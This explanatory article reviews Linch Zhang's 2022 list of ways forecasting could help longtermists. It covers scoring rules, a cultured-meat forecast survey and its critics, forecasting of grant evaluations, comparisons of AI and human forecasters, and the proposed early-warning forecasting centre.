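# "Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future": Linch Zhang's 2022 list and what became of its ideas

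## What does the post propose?

*Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future* is a short essay that Linch (Linchuan) Zhang posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 March 2022. Zhang was then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit that studies subjects ranging from animal welfare to AI policy. The essay lists five uses of forecasting for people who want to improve the distant future, and a sixth that Zhang lists separately because it works in a different way.

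Zhang wrote for readers who already shared many of the ideas of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many members accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. *The discount rate is not zero* gives the philosopher William MacAskill's summary of the case for this view: future people matter morally, there will probably be vast numbers of them, and they have no voice in decisions that affect them. Longtermists therefore pay close attention to existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. They have to choose between projects now, often with no prospect of seeing how their choices turn out.

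### Forecasts and how to score them

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event using human judgment, or now an AI system's, instead of a fixed statistical model. Its practitioners try to make such estimates checkable. Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini give a typical example in *#1*, the April 2022 issue of their newsletter Future Matters. They had asked on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, whether the FTX Future Fund, a new grantmaker, would give more to longtermist causes in 2022 than Open Philanthropy, until then by far the largest funder. On 22 April the users' combined forecast was 75%.

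A question like that is useful only if someone specifies in advance what will count as a yes, including whether promised money counts or only money paid, by what date, and according to whose accounts. Forecasters call settling a question by such a rule "resolution".

Once the question resolves, anyone can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who knows nothing can guarantee that score, which is much better than the 0.64 for a confident miss.

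Because the gap is squared, forecasters do best by stating their honest estimate. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. If the true chance is 80%, the expected score is 0.16 for stating 80%, 0.20 for stating 100%, and 0.25 for stating 50%.

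Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About eight in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 80% occur. Calibration is valuable, but it doesn't measure how well a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 80% on half the mornings and 20% on the others, and gets both frequencies right, is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because she is better at telling wet days from dry ones.

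A single good score is weak evidence of skill, because it can come from luck or from choosing easy questions. Forecasting tournaments address both problems by having many people forecast the same questions, often dozens of them, and scoring everyone once the answers are known. People with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts are called superforecasters, a term most closely associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research group Zhang mentions.

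In prediction markets, forecasters win or lose real or pretend money instead of being scored. They trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens. A price of 75 cents represents a 75% probability, because a trader who thinks the chance is 85% expects to make ten cents on each contract and has a reason to keep buying until the price rises.

### The list

Zhang sets out the five main uses in this order:

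1. Researchers pick out the forecastable questions in their own work and either forecast the answers themselves or hand the questions to skilled forecasters, who may be more accurate and whose time usually costs less.
2. Before a funder decides on a grant, forecasters predict what a careful evaluation of the project would conclude some years later if the money went through.
3. People with strong forecasting records publish estimates of existential risk, and these give students, policymakers and outside researchers a reason to take the risks seriously.
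4. Large public tournaments train forecasters and show who is good at it. Some of those people may turn out to be good at research or grantmaking too.
5. Accurate, calibrated long-range forecasts, which Zhang calls "the dream", would help longtermists decide what to work on and how.

The post separately considers promoting forecasting to everyone, as a way to improve how society reasons. Zhang is unsure even whether the effect would be good, because better reasoning would also help people with bad aims, and altruists might lose an advantage they now have. Zhang puts the chance that such efforts do more good than harm at about 60%, and has the impression that many colleagues would say 80 to 90%.

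In a footnote, Zhang defines the 60% as the chance of ending up with this view after about 1,000 hours of thought, using only facts that a person with unlimited internet access could easily have found in early 2022. This is a sensible way to put a number on a philosophical opinion, but nobody can resolve the forecast without spending the 1,000 hours, so it isn't subject to the scoring that gives forecasting its credibility.

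### Short-range and long-range forecasts

*Early-warning Forecasting Center*, a companion post published the same day, contains the thesis that connects most of the list. In it, Zhang proposes an organisation that would watch for approaching catastrophes and alert people able to respond. Zhang defines short-range forecasts as those covering about one week to three years ahead, and long-range forecasts as those covering more than ten years ahead. Most work on forecasting is short-range, but Zhang observes that most of the reasons people give for valuing forecasting concern the long range.

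The difference matters because forecasters learn from how their predictions turn out. Someone who answers a hundred one-year questions in early 2022 has a track record by early 2023, but someone who answers a hundred thirty-year questions has none until 2052. Until then, nobody can tell good methods from bad ones by their results. Zhang admits not knowing how people could get much better at long-range forecasting, how they could efficiently check whether they were improving, or whether the right methods would look anything like existing ones.

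Zhang argues in both posts that better short-range forecasts would help longtermists even if long-range forecasting never improves. The early-warning centre is one extended example, and the list gives others. Winners of public tournaments, another of the proposals, could go on to work at the centre. Zhang describes the list, apart from "the dream" itself, as "mostly agnostic" about long-range forecasting.

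Two of Zhang's ideas go beyond short-range forecasting. In the worked example for grantmaking, forecasters predict an evaluation five years after a project gets its money. Five years is neither short-range nor long-range by Zhang's definitions, which leave a gap between three and ten years. This is probably harmless, although forecasters would wait longer for their scores. The outreach idea has a bigger problem. The forecasters would earn their reputations on short-range questions, but an estimate of existential risk over several decades is a long-range forecast, and its value as a reason for concern depends on whether their skill carries over. Zhang elsewhere treats this as a hypothesis that "many people have and I somewhat share".

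One reader of the companion post objected to its thesis, writing that Zhang had explained how to organise short-range forecasting but had offered little evidence that it would be useful. The reader asked what people could do with a few weeks' warning that they could not do otherwise, how much those actions would be worth, and whether one could work back from them to an estimate of cost-effectiveness. Zhang replied that the title had represented the contents poorly and that the piece was really an argument from a single hypothetical example. Zhang later changed the title. The reply clarified the post's aim but did not answer the reader's questions. They also apply to the list, where Zhang gives reasons for each idea and names some projects already under way, but reports no results.

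### What Zhang claimed for the list

Many of the ideas had been circulating among EA forecasters for some time. Zhang had not kept careful track of which were original and suggested that readers assume none were. The post's value was in collecting the ideas in one place, along with Zhang's opinions at the time. Six people commented on drafts, including Peter Wildeford, one of the two chief executives of Rethink Priorities, and Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, who were awarding prizes that spring for writing about forecasts.

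Zhang also calls the list overlapping and incomplete, and invites readers to expand it. As an example of the overlap, one tournament could recruit newcomers, train them and answer a researcher's questions. Zhang left for later the work of ranking the ideas and choosing between specific projects, including grants to make and organisations to start. Zhang also put off red-teaming, a deliberate attempt to find what is wrong with a plan. Zhang only hints at a ranking, by rating help for researchers as moderately valuable but very practicable, and easier to try out than the other ideas.

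### How readers used it

The post drew little discussion, with six comments and 43 points from readers' votes, compared with 62 points for the companion post. In one comment, Zhang announced a small trial of the post's advice about research, in which Sage, a forecasting consultancy, would be paid to turn the post's main uncertainties into forecasting questions. Zhang posted the same announcement under the companion post, where a reader later asked whether the trial had worked out. The answer was "Sort of!", because Sage had written some questions but Zhang had never got around to reviewing them. The trial provides almost no evidence about forecasting, but it does show that researchers need time to review what forecasters send them, which the list leaves out.

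Another commenter asked about Zhang's admission that the tools for predicting grant evaluations were not ready. The commenter wanted to know what keeps platforms such as Metaculus from working at the necessary scale, and what Zhang meant by "better ontologies", the categories that evaluators would use to describe projects and their effects. Nobody answered in the thread. Two comments concerned public reasoning. In one, a reader put the chance that improving it does good at 80 to 90%, the same estimate Zhang had attributed to the average colleague. The last two comments were a question and a one-line answer about a footnote in which Zhang gives only about a 35% chance that speeding up science a little further does more good than harm.

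By March 2025 the forum listed thirteen pages that linked to the post, but that count overstates the outside attention it received. Six are reports and job advertisements from Zhang's own employer, one is the companion post, and two are copies of the same grant report.

Rethink Priorities (2022) lists the post among the work of its General Longtermism team in its mid-year update. Kieran Greig (2022), in *Rethink Priorities’ 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*, also lists it in an appendix of the year's output, but discusses none of its ideas there. Greig writes that the organisation is usually a step or two removed from direct work and finds its own impact hard to determine. According to the report, Rethink Priorities had set up the team largely to help the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaker in the Metaculus question, find projects that could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars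 a year. By November 2022 the fund no longer existed and the team was looking for other backers, which is unlikely to have helped the follow-up work that Zhang had called for.

The job advertisements mentioned the post even more briefly. When Rethink Priorities (2023) advertised for someone to lead a possible incubator for longtermist projects, it listed the post among its recent accomplishments, in half of a sentence that also mentioned work on nanotechnology. It repeated that line in August 2023, when it was looking for a founder to build up university programmes for careers in AI policy.

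Van der Merwe and Stafforini, who had no such tie to the organisation, summarise the post in their newsletter as an account of how short-range forecasting can serve longtermist goals, and list research, grantmaking, outreach and talent training. They leave out long-range forecasting and public reasoning, the two ideas Zhang had been least sure about.

The link to the post that comes closest to a funding decision is in a report by the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. Zhang was one of the fund's managers. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a grant of $200,000 to three people building Manifold Markets, a site where users create prediction markets in play money. In a note on the grant, Zhang mentions having several theories of how Manifold, and forecasting in general, could make the future better, "some of which is implicitly covered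 here". The word "here" evidently links to the post, since the forum lists the report among the pages that link to it.

The post cannot have prompted the grant, however, because the fund made it in February 2022, a month before Zhang published the list. In a note, Zhang gives two reasons for recommending the grant. It would draw three capable engineers into EA work, and it would support a software team that was developing its product much faster than other forecasting projects. Zhang writes that these reasons were enough on their own, without the general case for forecasting, and that the grant was not at the time a bet on play-money prediction markets.

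## Can forecasts improve research and grantmaking?

### Handing research questions to forecasters

Only some research questions suit forecasters. In Zhang's account, these questions are mostly about the future, can be settled by a fairly objective rule, and are better answered by comparison with similar past cases than by a detailed model of the subject. They also require a judgment about something already specified. For example, a researcher studying nuclear risk could ask forecasters whether a certain treaty will still be in force at the end of 2027, but would have to look elsewhere for ideas for a better treaty.

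She can forecast the answers to such questions herself or delegate this to skilled forecasters, who can also help find and word the questions. Delegating may produce more accurate answers at a lower cost, and Zhang notes that a funder can probably buy extra hours of forecasting more easily than extra hours of experienced research.

Delegating saves money only if it takes up little of the researcher's own time, and good questions have proved hard to write. Sage, the consultancy that Zhang hired, originally planned to build a platform and a paid team to forecast questions relevant to high-impact research. Its founders reported that the forecasting pilot "didn't go that well". They struggled to write questions that would resolve and that also bore on the main disagreements in AI governance, and talented forecasters had little time to spare. Zhang's own commission produced written questions but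 stalled at the review. Money need not be the obstacle, since Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions* gives the price of a similar job, a list of questions about AI capabilities in 2025, as $7,275.

Rethink Priorities made larger attempts. It held a forecasting tournament on nuclear risk with Metaculus and posted questions about EA philanthropy on the site. It also surveyed forecasters about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, and that survey later became the subject of a dispute.

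### The cultured-meat survey

Neil Dullaghan and Zhang wanted to know whether philanthropists could help farmed animals by speeding up the development of cultured meat. For Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* (2022), they wrote 29 questions and paid six people to spend 15 hours each answering them, about half an hour per question. Five were highly ranked Metaculus forecasters and one was a cultured-meat scientist. The six could not see one another's answers.

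The panel's combined forecast gave a 54% chance that annual sales of cultured meat would stay below 100,000 metric tons through the end of 2051. It gave a 9% chance that sales would pass 50 million tons, roughly 5 to 7% of the expected demand for meat and seafood. Dullaghan and Zhang concluded that a small push was unlikely to make cultured meat widely available soon. They suggested that funders might do better to support the industry over the long term, or to back alternatives to it.

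Three years later The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two specialists to assess the survey. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* presents their verdicts. David Manheim, an economist and forecaster, gave the survey 85 out of 100, and Estere Seinkmane, a biologist in the field, gave it 70. Both, however, thought the survey was too pessimistic.

One of Manheim's objections is to how the survey combined the forecasts. Dullaghan and Zhang converted each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the six (the sixth root of their product), and converted the result back to a probability. This method is reasonable, as Manheim grants, but it gives extra weight to forecasts close to zero or one. Two of the six panellists put the chance of passing 50 million tons above 40%. A simple average would therefore have been above 13%, and the other four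 forecasts, combined by the survey's method, must have been below 4%. A funder who sees only the combined forecast of 9% would not guess that the panellists disagreed so much.

Manheim also found that a table given to the panel misstated the cost of one ingredient by a factor of a thousand. One of the survey's authors replied that this looked like a typo and might have influenced the answers a little, but that it was unclear who had used the table.

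Seinkmane objected mainly that the survey was out of date. The panel had given about even odds that the field would have more than 250 researchers in 2036. By 2025 an industry directory already listed 220, most of them heads of research groups, so the full number was almost certainly higher. Companies were also claiming costs below $20 per kilogram, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. None of this settles how much cultured meat they will sell. Like the panel, Manheim still expects sales to fall short of 100,000 tons in 2031, but thinks the panel's 46% chance of reaching that level by 2051 is far too low.

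Manheim says the survey reduced philanthropic funding for cultured meat. If so, the forecast may have helped make itself true, because an industry with less money will probably produce less. In the comments on Marcus Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), another reader counts Zhang's work on cultured meat as a success that plausibly led to a better use of millions of dollars. Both think forecasts changed where money went, but they disagree about whether the change was good. The first production questions do not resolve until the end of 2031, and even then nobody will know what would have happened with more funding.

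A low probability is not enough to rule out funding either. Manheim argues that even a 9% chance of such a large industry could make it a good investment. Metaculus' *How Much Cultured Meat Will There be by 2050?* announced a follow-up tournament in which forecasters could respond to news as it came in.

### Forecasting a later evaluation

The cultured-meat panel also answered two questions of the kind Zhang recommends to grantmakers, about how impartial evaluators in 2036 would judge $10 million spent on cultured meat this decade. The panel gave a 36% chance that the evaluators would prefer it to spending the money on plant-based meat, and a 22% chance that they would prefer it to expanding Open Philanthropy's existing grants for farmed animals.

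Questions like these get round a basic difficulty with longtermist grants. Nobody can observe how much a grant reduced the chance of human extinction, so a forecast of that quantity would never resolve. A forecast of what a particular team will conclude about the grant can resolve. In Zhang's example, a funder is considering Project X, and the procedure would run like this:

1. The funder describes a future evaluation. Five years after Project X receives a stated sum, evaluators of a stated calibre will spend a stated number of hours estimating how far it reduced existential risk.
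2. Forecasters predict that estimate on the assumption that the project gets the money. They give a range of possible verdicts with a probability for each.
3. The funder weighs the forecast alongside its other evidence and decides.
4. If the project got the money, the evaluators report after five years and the forecasters receive their scores. If it did not, the question lapses.

The forecasters do well by predicting the evaluators' judgments, whether or not those judgments are right. If the evaluators tend to overrate projects with well-written progress reports, a good forecaster will predict high marks for those projects. The forecasts therefore can't be a better guide to a project's value than the evaluations they predict.

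Forecasts can save a funder time by replacing most of its evaluations. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants and a careful evaluation of each takes 40 hours, for a total of 4,000 hours. If forecasters instead spend 10 hours on each grant, and evaluators examine only 10 grants chosen at random, the total is 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 hours. The arrangement saves time as long as each forecast takes less than 36 hours. Forecasters have a reason to take care over all 100 grants if the funder chooses the ten only after the forecasts are in. But the funder can check only ten forecasts against evaluations, so luck can matter a good deal when it uses those results to judge the other 90.

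Zhang mentions that Ozzie Gooen and Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) had run several experiments along these lines, but gives no results. Zhang saw two obstacles. One was the engineering needed to forecast at scale. A funder with several hundred applications would need to produce questions, assign forecasters and combine their answers before its deadline.

The other was the evaluators' lack of good categories, or "ontologies". Suppose one grant pays for a conference on preventing pandemics and another for a course on AI policy. Unless the evaluators have agreed how to compare a participant's career change with a change in the law, forecasters must guess the evaluators' method as well as the projects' results. Zhang expected more bottlenecks but saw no strong reason in principle why the approach couldn't work.

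### Why "if funded" can mislead

The second step of the procedure risks confusing conditional forecasts with causal ones. A conditional forecast gives the probability that a project succeeds if it gets the money, while a causal forecast gives the difference the money would make. When funders are good at picking stronger projects, getting a grant is evidence that a project was already strong, so a high conditional forecast can partly reflect that strength rather than the effect of the money.

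Another invented example shows how large the error can be. Half of the applications a funder receives are strong and half are weak, but the forecasters cannot tell which are which. The funder can tell fairly well, and accepts 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones.

| | Succeeds with a grant | Succeeds without one | Gain from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong project | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
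| Weak project | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

Four in five of the funded projects are strong, so (0.8 × 60%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 52% of them succeed. Only one in five of the rejected projects is strong, so (0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 16% of those succeed. Forecasters who say 52% if funded and 16% if not are perfectly calibrated, but the 36-point gap overstates the effect of the grants. A grant raises the average applicant's chance of success by only 15 points, and the rest of the gap comes from the funder's skill in choosing projects. If the funder took the forecasts as a reason to stop choosing carefully and gave out grants at random, only 40% of its funded projects would succeed.

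A funder could avoid this problem by drawing lots among borderline applications, since the winners would then be no stronger on average than the losers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes another remedy. Alexander discussed the problem with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research organisation that Tetlock co-founded. The forecaster considers every combination of the relevant background facts and compares cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to consider but not for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on including the right facts. In the example above, the forecasters would need some way of telling strong projects from weak ones.

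Causal forecasts are hard to test because history happens only once. FRI's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

### When the forecasters are AI systems

Zhang's case for delegation assumed human forecasters. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters for a question costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems now answer ordinary short-range questions about as accurately as the best people, for a small fraction of the cost. If they did the forecasting in the 100-grant example, almost all of its 1,000 hours would disappear, leaving the 400 hours of evaluation.

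Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) continuing test of AI forecasters. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14 to 16%. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The comparison also relies on extrapolation, because FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

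Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what the test measures, though the company sells human forecasts and so has a stake. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, and FRI treats these as the better test of judgment about unusual events. Good Judgment points out that they include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is very unlike the questions its clients ask. AI systems may also rely on the market prices they see. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. This matters for delegation because a researcher's own question usually has no market price to copy.

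Metaculus, however, got a similar result from a direct contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would finish at least that far apart about 94% of the time (p = 0.935), so the lead is no evidence of a real difference. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In the 2026 contest, professionals still took the top four individual places when Metaculus ranked people and AI systems together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a separate competition, the summer's Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that makes one such system.

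Grantmakers need conditional forecasts, which are harder than ordinary ones. Alexander reports that FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed top superforecasters. A new experiment should give a better measure within a few months. Funders of AI safety work also face the problem that human and AI forecasters have both tended to underestimate AI progress.

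Cheap forecasts help research more, because many of its questions are ordinary. FRI's chief executive expects that researchers will soon be able to ask exactly the question they care about, supply confidential documents, and get detailed reasons with the answer. AI systems could also draft many questions, which would help with the problem that made Sage's pilot fail, though someone would still have to decide which questions matter.

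### Has the money improved any decisions?

Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, thinks EA funders should stop paying for forecasting. Abramovitch estimates that they have spent nearly $100 million on it, mostly on platforms, tools and research, and sees few "demonstrably better decisions" as a result. By contrast, animal charities can point to hens freed from cages, and malaria charities to lives saved. Abramovitch thinks forecasting's supporters started with a tool they enjoyed using and then looked for problems it might solve.

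The total is approximate. Abramovitch had listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, as receiving millions. A member of the Centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from clients. Abramovitch accepted the correction. The member agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, but blamed funders for neglecting work inside the institutions that make decisions.

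In a long reply to Abramovitch's essay, FRI's chief executive writes that the institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot assess these claims. The reply gives one public example. In FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of their abilities. They also indicated that progress on those tests would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, later invited applications for grants to develop better benchmarks. FRI heard that the tournament had played a role in this, and the funder's public announcement cites the tournament.

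This is a substantive answer to Abramovitch because it connects particular forecasts to a particular funding decision, but it still falls some way short of what Abramovitch asked for. The tournament only partly inspired the programme, and the example does not show that the programme was a better use of the money than whatever Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded. The chief executive concedes that forecasting's impact has been "far from the dream" and wants it compared more rigorously with that of think tanks and other research organisations.

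A commenter who works at Founders Pledge, which has also funded forecasting, defends it on different grounds. The commenter argues that no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%, so further gains in precision are probably not worth paying for. In this view, the benefit comes from what people must do to produce a forecast, such as asking a useful question and bringing their disagreements into the open. If that is right, accuracy contests between people and AI systems don't measure much of the value, and an organisation that simply gets its forecasts from an AI system may lose that value.

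The most concrete example in the debate comes from an economist who uses forecasts to plan experiments. Researchers need a rough idea of how large an effect will be to decide how many participants to recruit, and other researchers' predictions can supply it. In the economist's own work, combining several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what remained, which together would eliminate about 84% of the original error. Combining just five forecasts gave much of the benefit. The economist is also planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which could provide the kind of evidence Abramovitch says is missing.

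Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often state probabilities for the outcomes of their grants and use the results to test and refine their judgment. Because the grantmakers make the forecasts themselves, this is closer to Zhang's advice that researchers forecast their own questions than to the prediction-evaluation setup. The organisation closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, after the fund had granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter on Abramovitch's essay. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. The commenter thought the change would make the grants more useful, because each would presumably have to meet the same standards as the other projects in its fund.

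## Can tournaments find talent, and can forecasters warn of a catastrophe in time?

### From tournaments to other jobs

A tournament that finds people who go on to do valuable work could be worth its cost even if nobody uses the forecasts. The organisers don't need to consider degrees or connections. Zhang expects tournaments to be most directly useful for hiring forecasters, and suggests more tentatively that they could also find researchers and grantmakers.

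The first step has worked roughly as Zhang imagined. The forecasting team Samotsvety won the CSET-Foretell tournament with a relative Brier score about twice as good as the runner-up's. One of Samotsvety's founders, Nuño Sempere, later started Sentinel with the entrepreneur Rai Sur to watch for approaching catastrophes. Sentinel's first four forecasters all belonged to Samotsvety, according to *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024).

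For the second step, supporters cite individual careers. Eli Lifland forecast with Samotsvety and went on to co-write AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Joel Becker, who traded on Manifold, became a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Peter Wildeford, a highly ranked forecaster on Metaculus, works on AI policy. But Wildeford was already running Rethink Priorities when Zhang wrote the list, so he is a poor example of a tournament finding talent. And nobody has compared the three with any other group, such as equally able people who never entered a tournament, or winners whose later research was mediocre.

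How useful a tournament is for hiring researchers depends on how strongly forecasting skill correlates with research skill. Suppose both skills follow a bell curve among a tournament's entrants, with a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The top 1% of forecasters are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean at forecasting. At research they would average 0.3 × 2.67 = 0.8 standard deviations above it, which is better than about 79% of entrants. If the correlation were 0.1, they would beat only about 60%. Three success stories are compatible with either correlation, so they don't show which is closer to the truth. A correlation of 0.3 would make a tournament a useful first filter, though a poor substitute for looking at someone's research.

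FRI has developed a short test for spotting promising forecasters, which could replace months of waiting for questions to resolve. To show that high scorers also become good researchers, someone would have to follow the people who took the test and have judges rate their later research without knowing their scores.

AI systems have weakened both steps. Funders have less need to hire people for ordinary short-range questions that software answers about as well, and an online tournament is a worse test of judgment when entrants can submit an AI system's answers as their own. A forecaster's sense of which questions deserve attention may remain valuable. Sur and Sempere (2025, posting as rai and NunoSempere) write in *Sentinel* that their forecasters want to spend less time reading social media and more time deciding what the software should look for.

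### How the early-warning centre would work

Zhang's companion post, *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, describes an employer for such people. Zhang compares the centre to a hedge fund, which turns large amounts of information into fairly accurate prices. The centre would instead produce probabilities, which it would keep private by default. It would employ between 50 and 1,000 people, attracted by high pay, prestige and the importance of the work. Most would support the forecasters by building data feeds, following the news, writing precise questions and dealing with the people who use the forecasts.

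For a pandemic, the work would run like this:

1. "Cold teams" go through all the centre's questions every three to twelve months. They might estimate the chance that a pandemic that kills everyone it infects will occur in the next year, and the chance that one will come from China, or from Wuhan in particular.
2. "Signal teams" watch for changes that bear on those estimates, such as unusually high rates of pneumonia in Wuhan or reports that laboratory researchers there are falling ill.
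3. "Hot teams" revise the numbers, ideally within 24 hours. If the danger looks serious, the centre moves more staff onto it to find out whether the alarm is real.
4. Once the combined probability passes a threshold that the centre has fixed in advance, it alerts trusted decision-makers, such as the staff of Open Philanthropy, and keeps updating the forecast for them.

In a footnote, Zhang provisionally defines the event to forecast as a disease that has no known cure, kills everyone it infects, has already infected more than 1,000 people, and spreads from each case to more than four others on average. If each round of infection takes five days, a three-week delay allows about four more rounds. At four new infections per case, 1,000 infections would become roughly 4⁴ × 1,000 = 256,000, so even a short warning could matter a great deal if people can act on it.

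Zhang admits that the plan is less clear for AI, because nobody yet knew which signs would show that a decisive moment was close. Researchers might work this out over the following decade, and Zhang wanted a trained organisation to be ready when they did. But forecasters have made conspicuous mistakes about AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one within months. Alexander describes this as part of a pattern of underestimates going back years, though some experts dispute that there is a problem. A centre that underestimated dangerous capabilities in the same way would reach its threshold too late.

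Zhang gives several reasons for keeping the forecasts private. Some might reveal dangerous information, such as which kind of outbreak would be hardest to stop. Privacy would also preserve altruists' advantage over less scrupulous actors, and the centre could publish the less sensitive forecasts later. Zhang prefers a firm to a prediction market because traders in a market with fewer than about 1,000 participants would waste a lot of effort duplicating one another's work. However, privacy would prevent outsiders from checking whether the centre was any good.

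### Most alarms would be false

Very rare events cause a difficulty for any warning system. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1%. The centre raises an alarm before 90% of catastrophes, and it also raises one in 1% of the years in which no catastrophe is coming. Over 100,000 such years, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
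| No catastrophe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. For half of them to be real, the centre would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. Checking more often makes the problem worse. If the 1% rate applied to each month instead of each year, more than 11% of safe years would contain a false alarm, and fewer than 1% of the years with alarms would contain a catastrophe.

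An 8% chance of catastrophe is still more than 80 times the normal risk, and is well worth acting on if the response isn't too expensive or disruptive. About one in twelve alarms would be real, so a response is worthwhile if its benefit in a real emergency is more than twelve times the expense and disruption it causes each time. Telling a few virologists would easily pass this test, but shutting airports might not. Well-calibrated forecasters already account for how rare catastrophes are, so they would put the 8% figure in their alert and let the recipients choose a response to match.

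The centre would find it very hard to measure its own error rates. With a false-alarm rate of 1% a year, it has a 90% chance of getting through its first decade without a false alarm, and even at 5% a year the chance is 60%. Its funders would therefore learn little about its false-alarm rate from ten years without one, and nothing about whether it would catch a real catastrophe. It would have to practise on smaller, more common events.

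Disease outbreaks are a natural place to practise, although researchers doubt the value of prediction markets in this area. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes the reaction to a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May 2026. Traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, first put the chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. An organisation that sent alerts at 10% would have sent one and then had to decide whether to withdraw it. The fall shows how much an alert can depend on the first few days of news, though it does not prove that 19% was too high given what traders knew at the time.

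### Would anyone act on a warning?

Zhang's own examples are discouraging. By Zhang's account, many people in EA recognised early that COVID-19 would be serious, and some bought food, hand sanitiser and masks, but very few bet against the stocks that a pandemic would hurt or did much to limit the damage in the first days. Some also foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine and bet on it, but nobody planned how to evacuate EA members there until the war had begun. EA's foresight about COVID-19 may not have been special, because shops in several cities had sold out of face masks by January 2020.

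These cases support the critic in the comments who asked what a few weeks' warning would allow people to do. The critic accepted that forecasters could usefully track the chance of an extreme pandemic, but doubted that anyone could state many similar questions precisely enough. Zhang's reply did not prove the value of lead time, and the post only sketches how two or three weeks' notice would have helped if COVID-19 had killed everyone it infected. Biosecurity specialists could have dropped their other work, some people could have isolated themselves, and others could have alerted friends in government.

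Zhang suggests attaching a crisis response unit to the centre as a remedy for inaction. Most members would work very part-time until an emergency came. A second variant would add a team that gathers open-source intelligence (OSINT), which comes from public sources. This could improve the forecasts, but Zhang worries that governments would see civilian intelligence as a threat. Zhang names Samotsvety's nuclear risk forecasts and the COVID-19 project Epidemic Forecasting as earlier work in the same spirit, but notes that both dealt with much less decisive events than the centre would.

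### Sentinel

Sentinel is the closest real counterpart to Zhang's centre. Sempere and Sur started it in March 2024 with $10,000, and they recommend Zhang's post as further reading on the idea. By August they had four forecasters and a reserve of ten people for emergencies, including specialists in biosecurity and AI. Their software used language models to go through about two million news items a week. The forecasters discussed what it found and published a weekly report.

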